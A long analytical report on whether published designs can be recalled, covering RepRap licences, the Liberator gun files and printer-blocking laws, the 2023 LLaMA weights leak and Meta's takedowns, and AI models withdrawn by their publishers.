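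A patent would have been the most useful legal right for stopping people from building the machine, but the RepRap team gave it up by publishing the design. The project worked against patents on purpose, and the notice urges contributors to publish their ideas so that nobody else can patent them. Only new inventions can be patented, and an invention generally stops counting as new once it is published, even for its inventor. The United States gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but most of Europe does not.

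### Companies that closed their later printers

The companies that grew out of RepRap could stop publishing their work, even though they could not easily take back what they had already published. MakerBot did this in September 2012 with the Replicator 2. Bre Pettis, its chief executive, said the company would not share the machine's physical design or its new control software, because exact copies made it harder to pay for development. Zach Smith, who had left the company by then, called the change a betrayal.

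MakerBot had good reason to worry about copies. Earlier that year, an engineer named Matt Strong had tried to raise money for the TangiBot, a copy of the original Replicator that would sell for several hundred dollars less. He failed, but the Chinese manufacturer FlashForge sold printers based on the same design. Closing the Replicator 2 did not stop this copying, because the files for the earlier machine were already circulating.

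Prusa Research moved away from openness more slowly. Its founder, Josef Průša, had become known for a simplified version of Mendel, and his Czech company published its printer designs for years. In March 2023, he complained that competitors were using open designs without sharing their own work, and the company withheld the electronics files for its new MK4. In 2025, he declared open hardware for desktop 3D printing effectively dead, blaming Chinese subsidies and patents. Late that year, the company published design files for its Core One printer under its own licence, which allows repairs and modifications but not the sale of machines made from the files. The plans for its older MK3 printers remained available under the GPL.

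Prusa Research kept publishing its printers' firmware while withholding hardware designs. The firmware is based on Marlin, a GPL program written by others, so the company had to share the source code of any version it distributed. Bambu Lab, a Chinese competitor with closed hardware, also released the source code of its slicing program, which it had adapted from Prusa's. Copyleft applied to the code these companies reused, but it restricted their hardware designs, such as the shape of a bracket or frame, much less.

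MakerBot and Prusa Research withheld later designs, but competitors could still build and improve the last open model. The companies gained an advantage only as their new machines became better than the old ones.

### What the licences on AI weights allow

Publishers of AI models have mostly not used the GPL. Many choose permissive licences, which let people modify a model without having to share their version. Z.AI has released models under the MIT licence, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. Meta wrote its own licence for the Llama models.

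| Licence | Does the text call the rights irrevocable? | What ends the licence? | Must the user delete the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL version 2 | No | Breach, automatically | No |
| GPL version 3 | Yes, if the user meets the conditions | Breach, with a chance to put it right | No |
| MIT | No | No clause on ending it | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents in the work | No |
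| Llama 3.1 | No | Meta may end it after a breach; it also ends if the user brings certain intellectual-property claims | Yes, after Meta ends it |

The MIT licence raises the same question as version 2 of the GPL, because it grants broad permission and has no clause on revocation. McGowan describes its conditions as little more than including a copyright notice and a warranty disclaimer, so it may be harder to argue than under the GPL that users have made a bargain. Estoppel would still protect people who had built something on the model, and people have relied on the MIT licence to keep mirrors of a withdrawn model online. Revocation is harder to argue for under Apache 2.0, because every contributor grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence.

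The Llama licence comes closest to a recall. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires separate permission for companies whose services already had more than 700 million monthly users when a model came out. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. The licence also has no equivalent of section 4 of the GPL, which expressly protects people who received their copies from someone who broke the terms.

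Still, this power does not let Meta recall a model from users who have kept to the terms, even if Meta later decides that the model is dangerous. To use it against someone who has broken them, Meta must learn of the breach and identify the user, and it cannot easily check whether that user has deleted a private copy.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

All these licences assume that the publisher has rights in the weights, but it is unclear whether copyright provides any. In the United States, copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone does not qualify a work for copyright, and a federal appeals court confirmed the need for a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). People choose a model's training data, architecture and settings, but an automatic procedure calculates its billions of weights.

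Copyright protects the machine code of an ordinary program, even though a computer produces it, because the code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote. That reasoning does not extend to the weights, since nobody wrote an earlier version of them. A developer might have a stronger claim in Britain, where the 1988 copyright act protects some computer-generated works without a human author. The European Union has a separate database right, but it protects investment in collecting existing data, and the EU's top court ruled in 2004 that the cost of creating new data does not count.

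No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in a model's weights. Two rulings from November 2025 were about other people's rights in the training material. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, while a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

If copyright does not cover weights, Meta could still enforce its licence as a contract against people who agreed to it. But a contract generally binds only its parties, so it would be hard to enforce the licence against a stranger who got the files from a file-sharing network. Copyright would let Meta act against that stranger too, and Meta relied on copyright when it sent takedown notices over the first LLaMA model in 2023.

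## The order to withdraw printable gun files, and laws aimed at printers

Nobody tried to recall RepRap, but in May 2013 the US State Department tried to recall another hardware design, the files for a 3D-printable pistol. It relied on export law, which applies no matter who owns the copyright.

### The order of May 2013

Defense Distributed, a non-profit organisation in Austin, Texas, uploaded the files for its pistol, the Liberator, on 5 May 2013, according to Snopes (2018). It put them on its own website, DEFCAD, which was a response to an earlier takedown by MakerBot, the printer company that grew out of RepRap. MakerBot had removed gun files from Thingiverse, its site for sharing printable designs, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, and DEFCAD hosted the files that MakerBot would not (AIwire, 2013).

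Within days, the State Department office that regulates arms exports wrote to Cody Wilson, the law student who founded Defense Distributed. American export rules cover technical information about weapons as well as weapons. The office regarded posting the plans online as exporting them (Export Law Blog, *DDTC Slams Stable Door After The Horses Have Bolted*, 2013).

The letter, which TCT Magazine printed, concerned the Liberator and nine other files. The office asked Wilson to apply within three weeks for a decision on whether the export rules covered each file. Until he had those decisions, he was to treat the files as controlled and remove them from public access. The Digital Media Law Project's *3D Printed Guns and the First Amendment* notes that the office worded this as a request, but says penalties would surely have followed if Wilson had ignored it. He took the files down. SiliconANGLE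 (2013) found the State Department's seal on the Liberator's page, with a notice that the government "claims control of the information".

By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. Copies were also on sites abroad, where US authorities could not reach them, according to the ABA Journal. RepRap had taken two and a half years to reach about 4,500 machines, though the two figures are not directly comparable because many people who downloaded the gun files probably never used them. Recalling the files would have required tracing the downloads, but the State Department wrote to the publisher and did not pursue the people who had downloaded them.

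The letter therefore got the files withdrawn within days of their release, but it did not recall them. In June 2026, the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) described the Liberator's design as widely available online.

Defense Distributed printed its prototype on a Stratasys Dimension SST, a commercial printer from the same product line as the machine that made the parts for the first Darwin. Within weeks of the files' release, an engineer in Wisconsin printed a version on a LulzBot A0-101, a consumer printer that sold for about $1,700 and was developed from RepRap designs.

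### The lawsuits, 2015 to 2026

Wilson applied for the decisions in June 2013, and the State Department took nearly two years to answer. In May 2015, Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the government was restricting its freedom of speech, and asked the courts to let it publish while the case went on.

In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to allow the files online while the case continued, mainly because publication cannot be undone. Defense Distributed could still publish the files later if it won, but if they went online first and it then lost, foreign websites would go on hosting them essentially forever. This argument only supported withholding files that were not yet public, and it implied that it was too late to withdraw the Liberator.

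In June 2018, the government settled, agreeing to let Defense Distributed publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. Wilson put the files back online on 27 July, but four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson stopped offering free downloads and began selling copies by mail to customers in the United States, since the export rules did not forbid domestic sales.

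In January 2020, the government issued rules that moved most civilian guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department's export controls to the Commerce Department's. A second Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files on 6 March 2020. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that injunction in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that the transfer had taken effect. The Commerce Department's rules still require a licence to post a file online if a machine can use it directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself.

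States passed their own restrictions. New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute printable gun files to people without a manufacturing licence, and Defense Distributed challenged the law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the Third Circuit appeals court accepted in 2026 that computer code can count as protected speech. But the court described code as inherently functional, so anyone who claims that protection has to show that their code expresses something. A federal court in Florida followed the same reasoning in a case about California's law and found too little evidence that the gun files were expressive.

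If other courts agree, states will find it easier to punish people who distribute the files. That could support more takedowns, but none of these rulings ordered people who had downloaded the Liberator since 2013 to delete it. A ban on possession would come closer to a recall, though the police would still have to find the copies. NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, describes Washington State's new law, HB 2320, as banning private individuals from possessing digital instructions for gun parts.

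### State laws on what a printer may print

Some states have shifted their attention from the files to the printers. They are worried about "ghost guns", homemade weapons that are hard to trace because they have no serial number. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites a Justice Department report on privately made guns that police recovered in crimes and reported to federal authorities. The number rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the report did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers.

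Prosecutors first asked manufacturers to act voluntarily. In 2025 Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, wrote to companies including Bambu Lab and Creality, urging them to make printers that detect and block gun parts. According to All3DP, nothing came of the request. Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026) reports that a national group of prosecutors sent a similar letter that year. New York had already written the idea into law by then.

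| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Chapter 55 | Signed 27 May 2026; sale ban not yet in force | Selling or delivering a printer that lacks blocking technology |
| California, AB 2047 | Law since 26 September 2026; sale ban depends on an industry standard | Selling a printer that lacks blocking technology |
| Washington, HB 2321 | Not enacted in the 2026 session | Selling a printer that lacks blocking technology |
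| Washington, HB 2320 | Signed 24 March 2026 | Making guns with printers, and possessing the files |
| Colorado, 2026 act | Enacted | Making guns and certain parts with printers |

Washington's legislature adjourned in March without requiring blocking technology. In May, the campaign group Everytown (2026) announced that New York had become the first state to require it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Three-Dimensional Printing Firearms & Components* (2026) describes a more conventional law, which forbids people to print guns but doesn't regulate the printers.

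New York legislators passed the requirement as part of the state budget, by 39 votes to 22 in the Senate and 93 to 47 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The law postpones the technical decisions. The state must convene a group of experts within 90 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). The experts have a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. The ban on selling printers that don't comply starts a year after that, which will be mid-2029 if every step takes the full time allowed. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until they decide that it is.

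California's legislature weakened its bill before passing it. The June 2026 version would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology, starting in December 2029. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's Department of Justice to start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for the technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue requirements, and the ban starts a year later. A standard that was ready for the first check could lead to a ban in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

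In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law will never take effect. He may be right about the outcome, but a standard does not have to require perfect detection, and the June version of the bill expressly allowed for some missed files.

### How a printer would recognise a gun part

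A program called a slicer cuts a digital model into layers and produces a long list of instructions, called G-code, which the printer follows one by one. The New York and California laws would bar a printer from starting any job until an algorithm had evaluated the file and found that it would not produce a banned item.

The check could take place in the slicer, in the printer or on a remote server. The slicer still has the whole three-dimensional shape to compare with known gun parts. But the printer must then refuse G-code from any other slicer, or the owner could avoid the check by switching programs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the laws, expects many manufacturers to choose this method. The approved slicer would add a cryptographic signature to each file, and the printer would reject files without one.

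Checking inside the printer is harder because the printer receives only movement instructions, not the object's overall shape. EFF cites a simple rectangular part that took 173,490 lines of G-code, or about 5 megabytes at roughly 30 characters a line. The Arduino Mega 2560, a circuit board common in RepRap printers, has 256 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. It can follow the instructions as they arrive, but it cannot rebuild the shape and search a library for a match. A simple printer would have to send each job to a server, which would require an internet connection and give somebody else a copy of everything the owner prints.

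The algorithm also needs examples of gun files. New York's law authorises the state to build a library of them, including scans of seized weapons, and to share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. To restrict the use of the files, the state would have to collect them and keep the library up to date. California's June bill would have required algorithms to recognise files that people commonly share on internet forums, and modified versions of them.

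The main technical problem is recognizing modified gun files. Many photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, but all notes of one kind look the same. EFF points out that guns have no fixed design, since parts of many shapes can perform the same few mechanical functions. If the algorithm blocks only close matches, small changes to a file may defeat it. If it blocks anything similar, it will also block toys, film props and ordinary machine parts. Stevenson's example is a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun.

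This is a strong objection to any promise that printers will be unable to make guns, but a weaker one to a system meant to recognise only the most popular files. New York's experts have to decide which standard the law requires, and how many harmless prints it is worth blocking to meet it.

### Home-built printers and open firmware

Both sale bans apply to suppliers of printers. New York's covers anyone who sells or delivers one, except for deliveries to licensed gunsmiths that the attorney general has approved. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and a company in the gun industry may have to pay $5,000 for each product. California's ban covers manufacturers and other sellers, except for printers that only make props for the entertainment industry.

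The rules would not cover a RepRap that someone builds at home from downloaded files and keeps. The builder has not sold or delivered a printer, and neither have the shops that supplied the motors and steel rods. A recall based on the kit companies' customer lists would also have missed this owner.

It is less clear whether the ban covers printer kits. New York defines a printer as a machine capable of making an object from a digital file, and a box of parts can't do that until somebody assembles it. But in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court allowed federal regulators to treat some gun-building kits as guns. Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the word "weapon" could cover an unfinished object whose intended function was clear. A New York court might apply the same reasoning to a printer kit. If it did, the ban would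 reach companies like MakerBot and Bits From Bytes, which supplied a large share of early RepRap-type machines.

Even a printer that meets the rules when it is sold may not stay that way, because its owner could replace the firmware, the program inside the printer that turns G-code into movement. Prusa Research's firmware is based on Marlin, a GPL program first released for RepRap-type printers in 2011. A manufacturer that added a gun check to Marlin would have to share the source code, as Prusa does, and any competent programmer could remove the check and post the result. Other owners would then only need to install it.

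A manufacturer could try to prevent this by making the printer reject firmware it has not signed. But Marlin is licensed under version 3 of the GPL, which generally requires a company that sells a consumer product containing the software to give buyers whatever they need to install a modified version, including any keys. To lock the printer, the manufacturer would have to write its own firmware or license someone else's. The Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy both opposed California's bill.

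California considered making it a crime to remove the block. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* identified this clause as the main difference from other states' proposals, and Techdirt's *California’s 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* objected that it would punish people for using open-source alternatives. The objection overstates the June version, which applied to owners only if they disabled the block with intent to manufacture firearms, so installing Marlin to get better prints would not have been an offence. The final law omits the crime, though California already prohibits people from printing guns without a manufacturer's licence. New York's blocking provisions also put no duty on owners, but the state's experts must recommend safeguards against circumvention.

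### Whether making it harder is enough

Supporters can accept most of these objections. Farrar writes that they are relying on friction, hoping that most would-be gunmakers will give up if the printer blocks the job. The market has changed in their favour since RepRap's early days. Lieb quotes a trade association's estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars. Most buyers probably wanted a machine that works out of the box. Even Forrest Higgs of the early RepRap team bought a kit rather than finish his own printer.

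New York and California are also large markets. Farrar expects manufacturers to feel enough pressure to put the technology into printers they sell elsewhere. Buying a printer in a neighbouring state would then no longer be an easy way around the law.

Everytown, which sponsored California's bill, told legislators about teenagers who had printed guns at home. In one case, police arrested a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished guns and two printers. A curious teenager who wants to print one gun might well give up if the printer blocks the file. Someone making 27 has more reason to look for different firmware, and installing it takes far less work than building a printer. Blocking would therefore work best on the people likely to make the fewest guns.

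The laws also do little about existing machines. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that California exempts them, so people can keep using printers they already have. Selling one second-hand may still be illegal, because the ban covers any sale and the law's text has no general exception for older printers.

EFF, a critic of these laws, warns that manufacturers could use the required lock to tie customers to their own software and materials, and that officials or copyright owners could later demand blocks on other objects. These harms would fall mainly on law-abiding owners, who have no reason to remove the lock. Whether the benefits outweigh these harms depends partly on how many crimes involve printed guns, and the published figures are poor. Everytown reports that recoveries of printed guns rose 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024,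 but a percentage doesn't show how many were recovered. EFF counters that nearly all gun violence involves commercially made weapons.

No state has yet tested the argument about friction, because neither sale ban is in force. If the bans take effect and the technology works, they will restrict people who buy a new printer and don't modify its software. The Liberator files will still circulate, and anyone with an older or home-built printer can still use them.

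## The LLaMA leak of 2023

In 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, with selected researchers, and someone leaked them about a week after Meta announced the models. Meta then tried to get other people's copies taken down. The State Department had not done this with the gun files ten years earlier, when it told only one publisher to remove them.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights under a licence for non-commercial research (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). People at universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply, and Meta would decide case by case. Its legal and policy staff had warned that people might misuse an open model and that Meta would be blamed, according to The New York Times (2023). The company released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000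 requests for access.

Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most tests. The smaller model could run on a single graphics processor. To let approved researchers study and retrain the models, Meta gave them the full files, so any of them could pass on an exact copy.

### The leak

The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the leak to 3 March, when a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* attributes the post to a user called "llamanon" and dates it to the evening of Thursday 2 March, Indian time. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to "save bandwidth". Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer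 who had the official files, told The Verge that the leaked files matched them.

A torrent identifies a set of files by a fingerprint calculated from their contents. People who want the files use the fingerprint to find one another and exchange pieces directly, so everyone who downloads can also upload. No central server holds the files, and they stay available as long as the people online have all the pieces between them.

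The leaker had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found it while waiting for the torrent to finish. The link still worked, and downloading the weights from Meta's servers was many times faster than using the torrent. That weekend he published a short script, llama-dl, so others could use the link too.

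Meta shut off the link within two hours, at about 2 a.m. Presser's time. Presser then copied all four models, about 235 gigabytes, to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. His script worked again ninety minutes after the link was shut off. He assumed that thousands of people had used the script, though he had no count.

Meta withdrew the link, which it could do quickly because the link led to its own servers, but it did not withdraw LLaMA as a whole. A spokesperson defended the policy of sharing models with researchers, and Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that Meta would continue its open research.

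### How a copyright takedown works

Meta used copyright law to try to get copies removed from other people's servers. Around 6 March, it asked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to remove LLaMA weights that users had uploaded.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, shields websites from paying damages for what their users upload. To keep that protection, a site has to remove material promptly when a copyright owner reports it. The report must identify the work and the address of the copy, and the sender must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner. No judge reads the notice first, so the procedure is quick and cheap.

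The uploader can contest the removal by sending a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA counter notice*, the uploader must agree to accept court papers from the person who complained, and a wait of 10 to 14 days follows. On Hugging Face, the copyright owner has 14 US business days to start legal action before the site may restore the files, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*.

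The takedown procedure therefore works best against people who don't answer. An anonymous uploader has a good reason not to answer, because a counter-notice requires a real name and address. But if an uploader had filed one, Meta would have had to sue or let the files return. If Meta sued, it might have had to prove that copyright covers model weights.

Hugging Face handled Meta's request more publicly than the law requires. In a post headed *Legal issue(s)*, its staff said they were investigating and asked both Meta and the uploader to comment there. The uploader replied that the repository (the project's folder of files) was "merely a dataset dump". In a later dispute between other parties, pierric wrote for the company, under the same heading, that it has to remove access when it receives a DMCA notice.

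Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a flagged repository had gone offline and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had cautioned users against uploading the weights. At least one of the disputed repositories, nyanko7's *LLaMA-65B*, did not stay down. In April 2025 it still offered the largest model as eight files of 16.3 gigabytes each.

### The notice to GitHub

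On 20 March, OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf about Presser's script. The repository contained only instructions for fetching the weights from elsewhere, but Meta (2023) complained of "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting.

GitHub users can copy a whole repository to their own account, and the copy is called a "fork". OpSec stated in its letter that all or most of the forks infringed Meta's rights to the same extent as the original. Because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network and removed 403 repositories that pointed to the weights.

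The weights were on Cloudflare's servers, which GitHub does not control, so Meta would have needed to send Cloudflare a separate notice. Somebody had also saved an early version of shawwn's *llama-dl* (2023) on a private server. The original page was readable on GitHub again by 2025.

A takedown request only works if it reaches someone who can delete the file, such as a hosting company. In a torrent, participants share the file directly with each other, so removing one leaves the rest sharing. Meta could have looked up the IP addresses of people sharing LLaMA and sued them one by one, as record companies once did over music, but it would have missed anyone who had already finished downloading, disconnected and kept the files.

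The notices also affected some users more than others. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all" (CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). He said the model was still relatively closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Researchers who wanted to follow the rules still had to wait for Meta's permission.

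### What people built in March

At first, many people who had the files could not easily use them. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that computing power would be the "number one constraint", because most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version. But by 5 March, one user quoted on shawwn's page was running the 65-billion-parameter model on a single rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

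The constraint lasted about a week for the smaller models. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an Apple laptop. It uses quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. Gerganov's program rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which can be stored in 4 bits, and this shrinks the file to 4 gigabytes.

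In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. By 13 March other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. The model was usable on a laptop, but these smaller devices ran it too slowly to be practical. The Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds to produce each word or part of a word, and the phone took 26.

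Willison later recalled that Gerganov had written in the program's instructions that he "hacked" it "in an evening". The program contained none of Meta's weights, so a takedown notice for the weights would not have covered it. Limiting access to expensive processors would have come too late to restrict the two smaller LLaMA models.

Other groups changed the model itself. LLaMA continued whatever text it received, so a user who typed a question might get more questions back. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen examples, can teach such a model to follow instructions. On 13 March a Stanford University team announced a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023).

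The Alpaca team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 similar ones for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The judges were few and had all helped develop Alpaca, so the test shows only that the models were roughly similar on tasks such as writing emails.

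Taori and colleagues withheld Alpaca's weights while they asked Meta for guidance on publishing them. They put up a public demo but later shut it down because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters. But they had already published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, so anyone with the leaked weights could make a similar model for under $100. Withholding Stanford's copy therefore did little to restrict access to such a model.

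Vicuna followed on 30 March, developed by students and academics at several universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and published the weights for non-commercial use. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the training cost as about $300. OpenAI's GPT-4, used as the judge, rated Vicuna's answers above those of LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90 percent of 80 questions. The developers called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

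Meta used 135,000 processor-hours to train the original 13-billion-parameter model, which would have cost about $210,000 at the hourly price that Vicuna's developers paid. The leak gave away the result of that training. Improving the model to make Vicuna took eight processors one day, or 192 processor-hours, about one seven-hundredth as much computing.

### Why derivatives make a recall harder

Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights, so a derivative usually keeps most of what the original could do. Even if Meta had somehow deleted every copy of LLaMA on 31 March, Vicuna's users would have kept a model that could do the same work as the 13-billion-parameter original and was easier to talk to. From then on, removing the capability also required finding the derivatives.

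Derivatives of LLaMA are harder to find than the original weights. A search for files with the same fingerprint as Meta's would miss every fine-tuned version. Even without fine-tuning, rounding the weights or converting them to another format changes the fingerprint. Each derivative has its own name, publisher and downloaders, who can make further versions.

RepRap had gone through the same change more slowly. About two years passed between Darwin and its successor, Mendel, whereas Vicuna came out 34 days after Meta announced LLaMA.

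Meta can still act when it knows who publishes a derivative. In May 2026 a project called Heretic said it had removed its modified Llama models after a notice from Meta's representative, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

### Llama 2 and the surviving copies

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", and asked Meta for its takedown notices and for any changes it had made to its policy on sharing models.

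After the leak, Meta's policy became more open. On 18 July it released Llama 2, with weights free of charge for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that open access is safer because many outsiders can find and fix problems, and it published an acceptable-use policy with the model. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reported more than 150,000 download requests in the first week.

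The leak may have encouraged this decision, but it probably didn't cause it. The New York Times traces Zuckerberg's interest in open models to a conversation with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, a few weeks before LLaMA came out. Four months after the GitHub notice, anyone who accepted the new licence could get a newer model from Meta. Llama 2's release did not change the terms on the original weights, but it left Meta with much less to gain from removing them.

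Copies of those weights are still easy to find. On 4 April 2023, two weeks after the GitHub notice, a user began uploading the largest model to Hugging Face again (huggyllama, *llama-65b*, 2023). That repository was still listed in March 2026. By August 2026, the menu beside Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* listed Llama 3, Llama 4 and newer Muse models, but not the original LLaMA.

By then, the old file format was a bigger obstacle to using LLaMA than Meta's legal action. *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF*, a page by PhilLovesCats, explains that current tools struggle with the original files and offers the 65-billion-parameter model in a format that llama.cpp can read. The page invites copyright owners to object. In September 2026 it showed 270 downloads in the previous month, compared with millions for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Few people want LLaMA now that better models are free, but those who do can still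 get it within hours.

### A legal claim that RepRap's owners lacked

Unlike RepRap's owners, Meta had never given the public permission to copy its files. The people who shared LLaMA on 4chan, GitHub and Hugging Face had no licence to do so, and Meta could object without revoking any permission. If copyright covers model weights, Meta's position was about as strong as a publisher's can be.

Meta's attempt to recall the LLaMA weights led to a withdrawal that lasted 90 minutes and to takedowns at two large hosting sites. Some of the takedowns were later reversed, but they may have deterred casual users in the first weeks. Nobody recalled the copies on private disks, and the capability remained available in the original weights, their derivatives and Llama 2.

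Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over the leak or demanded that individual downloaders delete their files, so the case is better evidence about takedown notices than about lawsuits. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its own records, but a judgment against the leaker would not have identified the people who had downloaded the torrent.

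## Four models withdrawn by their own publishers

Meta was trying to contain files it had never offered to the public. The publishers of four other models released them under licences that let anyone copy them, and later removed their own copies. Runway, an AI company in New York, withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Microsoft withdrew the language model WizardLM-2, the speech generator VibeVoice and the image generator Mage-Flow.

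| Model | Licence | Time on the publisher's page | Reason the publisher gave | Latest sign of a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | 22 months, to August 2024 | Planned retirement of old models | August 2026 |
| WizardLM-2 | Apache 2.0 | A few hours in April 2024 | Missed safety test | October 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Large | MIT | About nine days, to September 2025 | Use that didn't fit its purpose | 2026 |
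| Mage-Flow | MIT | About eight days in July 2026 | None found | September 2026 |

### A dispute between partners

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich developed it with computing power from the company Stability AI. When Runway posted version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, Stability AI asked the site to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property.

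Hugging Face flagged the page but left the model up while it waited for a formal legal request. Its staff did not know what the two companies had agreed, so they asked both to explain themselves in public. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then dropped their takedown request.

One commenter argued that Stability AI had no case, because the licence on earlier versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to copy the model and its derivatives. Version 1.5 was such a derivative, made by further training the weights of version 1.2, according to DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. But a right to make derivatives does not oblige anyone to publish them, so the licence alone did not determine whether Runway was free to release this one over its partner's objection.

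Another commenter joked about typing the download command while reading the thread. Stability AI's request did not get the file removed, but everyone following the dispute learned from it that the file might soon disappear. Even a successful takedown would have left version 1.4 in circulation, and a third commenter pointed out that people had quickly learned to turn off that version's filter for sexual images.

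### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures listed by LAION, a non-profit that publishes a huge index of online images and their captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION took the index offline at once. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION released a new version eight months later, with more than 2,000 suspect links removed.

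Deleting links from the index did not change models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work but said the next step was to stop distributing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". But days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised another possible reason in its headline. The timing suggests that outside pressure played a part, though Runway's explanation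 is also plausible for a two-year-old model.

By 7 September, an account called SD v1.5 community was offering the same weights on the same site. Early in 2025, its copy had 3.77 million downloads a month, and a related model for filling in parts of a picture had 3.31 million. Later that year, the main model still had 2.36 million, but the other had only 476,000.

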